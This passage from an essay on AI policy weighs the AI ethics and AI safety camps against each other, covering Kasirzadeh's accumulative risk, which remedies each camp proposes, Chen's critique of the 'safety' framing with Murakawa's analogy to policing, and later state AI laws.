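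This reply is fair, but it moves the argument to how to compare harms, which the two camps already disagree about. The advantage is that anyone who wants to put extinction or discrimination first has to defend that ranking openly instead of relying on a definition.

Accumulative risk raises a different difficulty. Kasirzadeh says that not every social risk could become existential, so her category is narrower, but it only includes harms that make society more fragile. If researchers found that biased hiring did not do this, it would drop out of the category, even though rejected applicants would be harmed just as much. Kasirzadeh could answer that a link to collapse adds to the ordinary reasons for dealing with social harms and does not replace them. That answer works as long as officials still consider the ordinary reasons when they decide which risks to list.

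### Borrowed harms and missing remedies

Other people may also adopt AI ethics scholars' concerns but not their remedies. The measures that Trippenbach and colleagues hope for do not include consent for the use of people's data, better pay for data workers or the end to general-purpose systems that Gebru and Torres wanted. A safety audit of a new model would also do little for someone who had already lost a job to an older one.

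The campaigners fear that public pressure might stop at "shallow interventions", such as age restrictions on chatbots, which would not build the capacity to govern AI more widely. For a parent, though, an age restriction might be the right remedy. The campaigners can reply that liability and testing would also protect children, and that without public pressure the technology industry's lobbyists will probably defeat all of these measures. Both points are reasonable, but neither settles whose remedy should come first when a legislature has time for only one.

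The broad definition of safety has a similar gap. It includes research to prevent discrimination but leaves out justice for people who have already suffered it, although Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept that one project can belong to several fields. A government could adopt the definition in good faith and fund better tests for bias without doing anything about compensation.

Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, objected to the word "safety". Chen, policy director of the research institute Data & Society, was responding to a speech in which Kamala Harris, then US vice-president, asked governments to address the "full spectrum" of AI risk, from threats to individuals to threats to humanity. He agreed that this was clever politics but feared that it would narrow demands for change to just auditing, evaluation and risk mitigation. People who object to mass data collection or the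 weakening of workers' power could then ask only for better-tested versions of the same systems.

He takes his precedent from the political scientist Naomi Murakawa. President Truman's administration promised black Americans a "right to safety" from white mobs, which it defined as freedom from "lawless violence". In Murakawa's account, this definition helped to legitimise violence that followed official procedures, and reformers ended up modernising the police. The analogy is more a warning than a proof, because many other things shaped American policing.

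Later AI laws partly support Chen's argument, since California's law on catastrophic risk relies mainly on disclosure. But the state bans on deepfakes and the limits on chatbots for minors go beyond paperwork. Supporters of a broad definition can add that safety regulators in other industries can ground aircraft and keep medicines off the market. Those powers would not meet all of Chen's concerns, because aviation safety regulators, for example, usually have no say in what airlines pay their workers.
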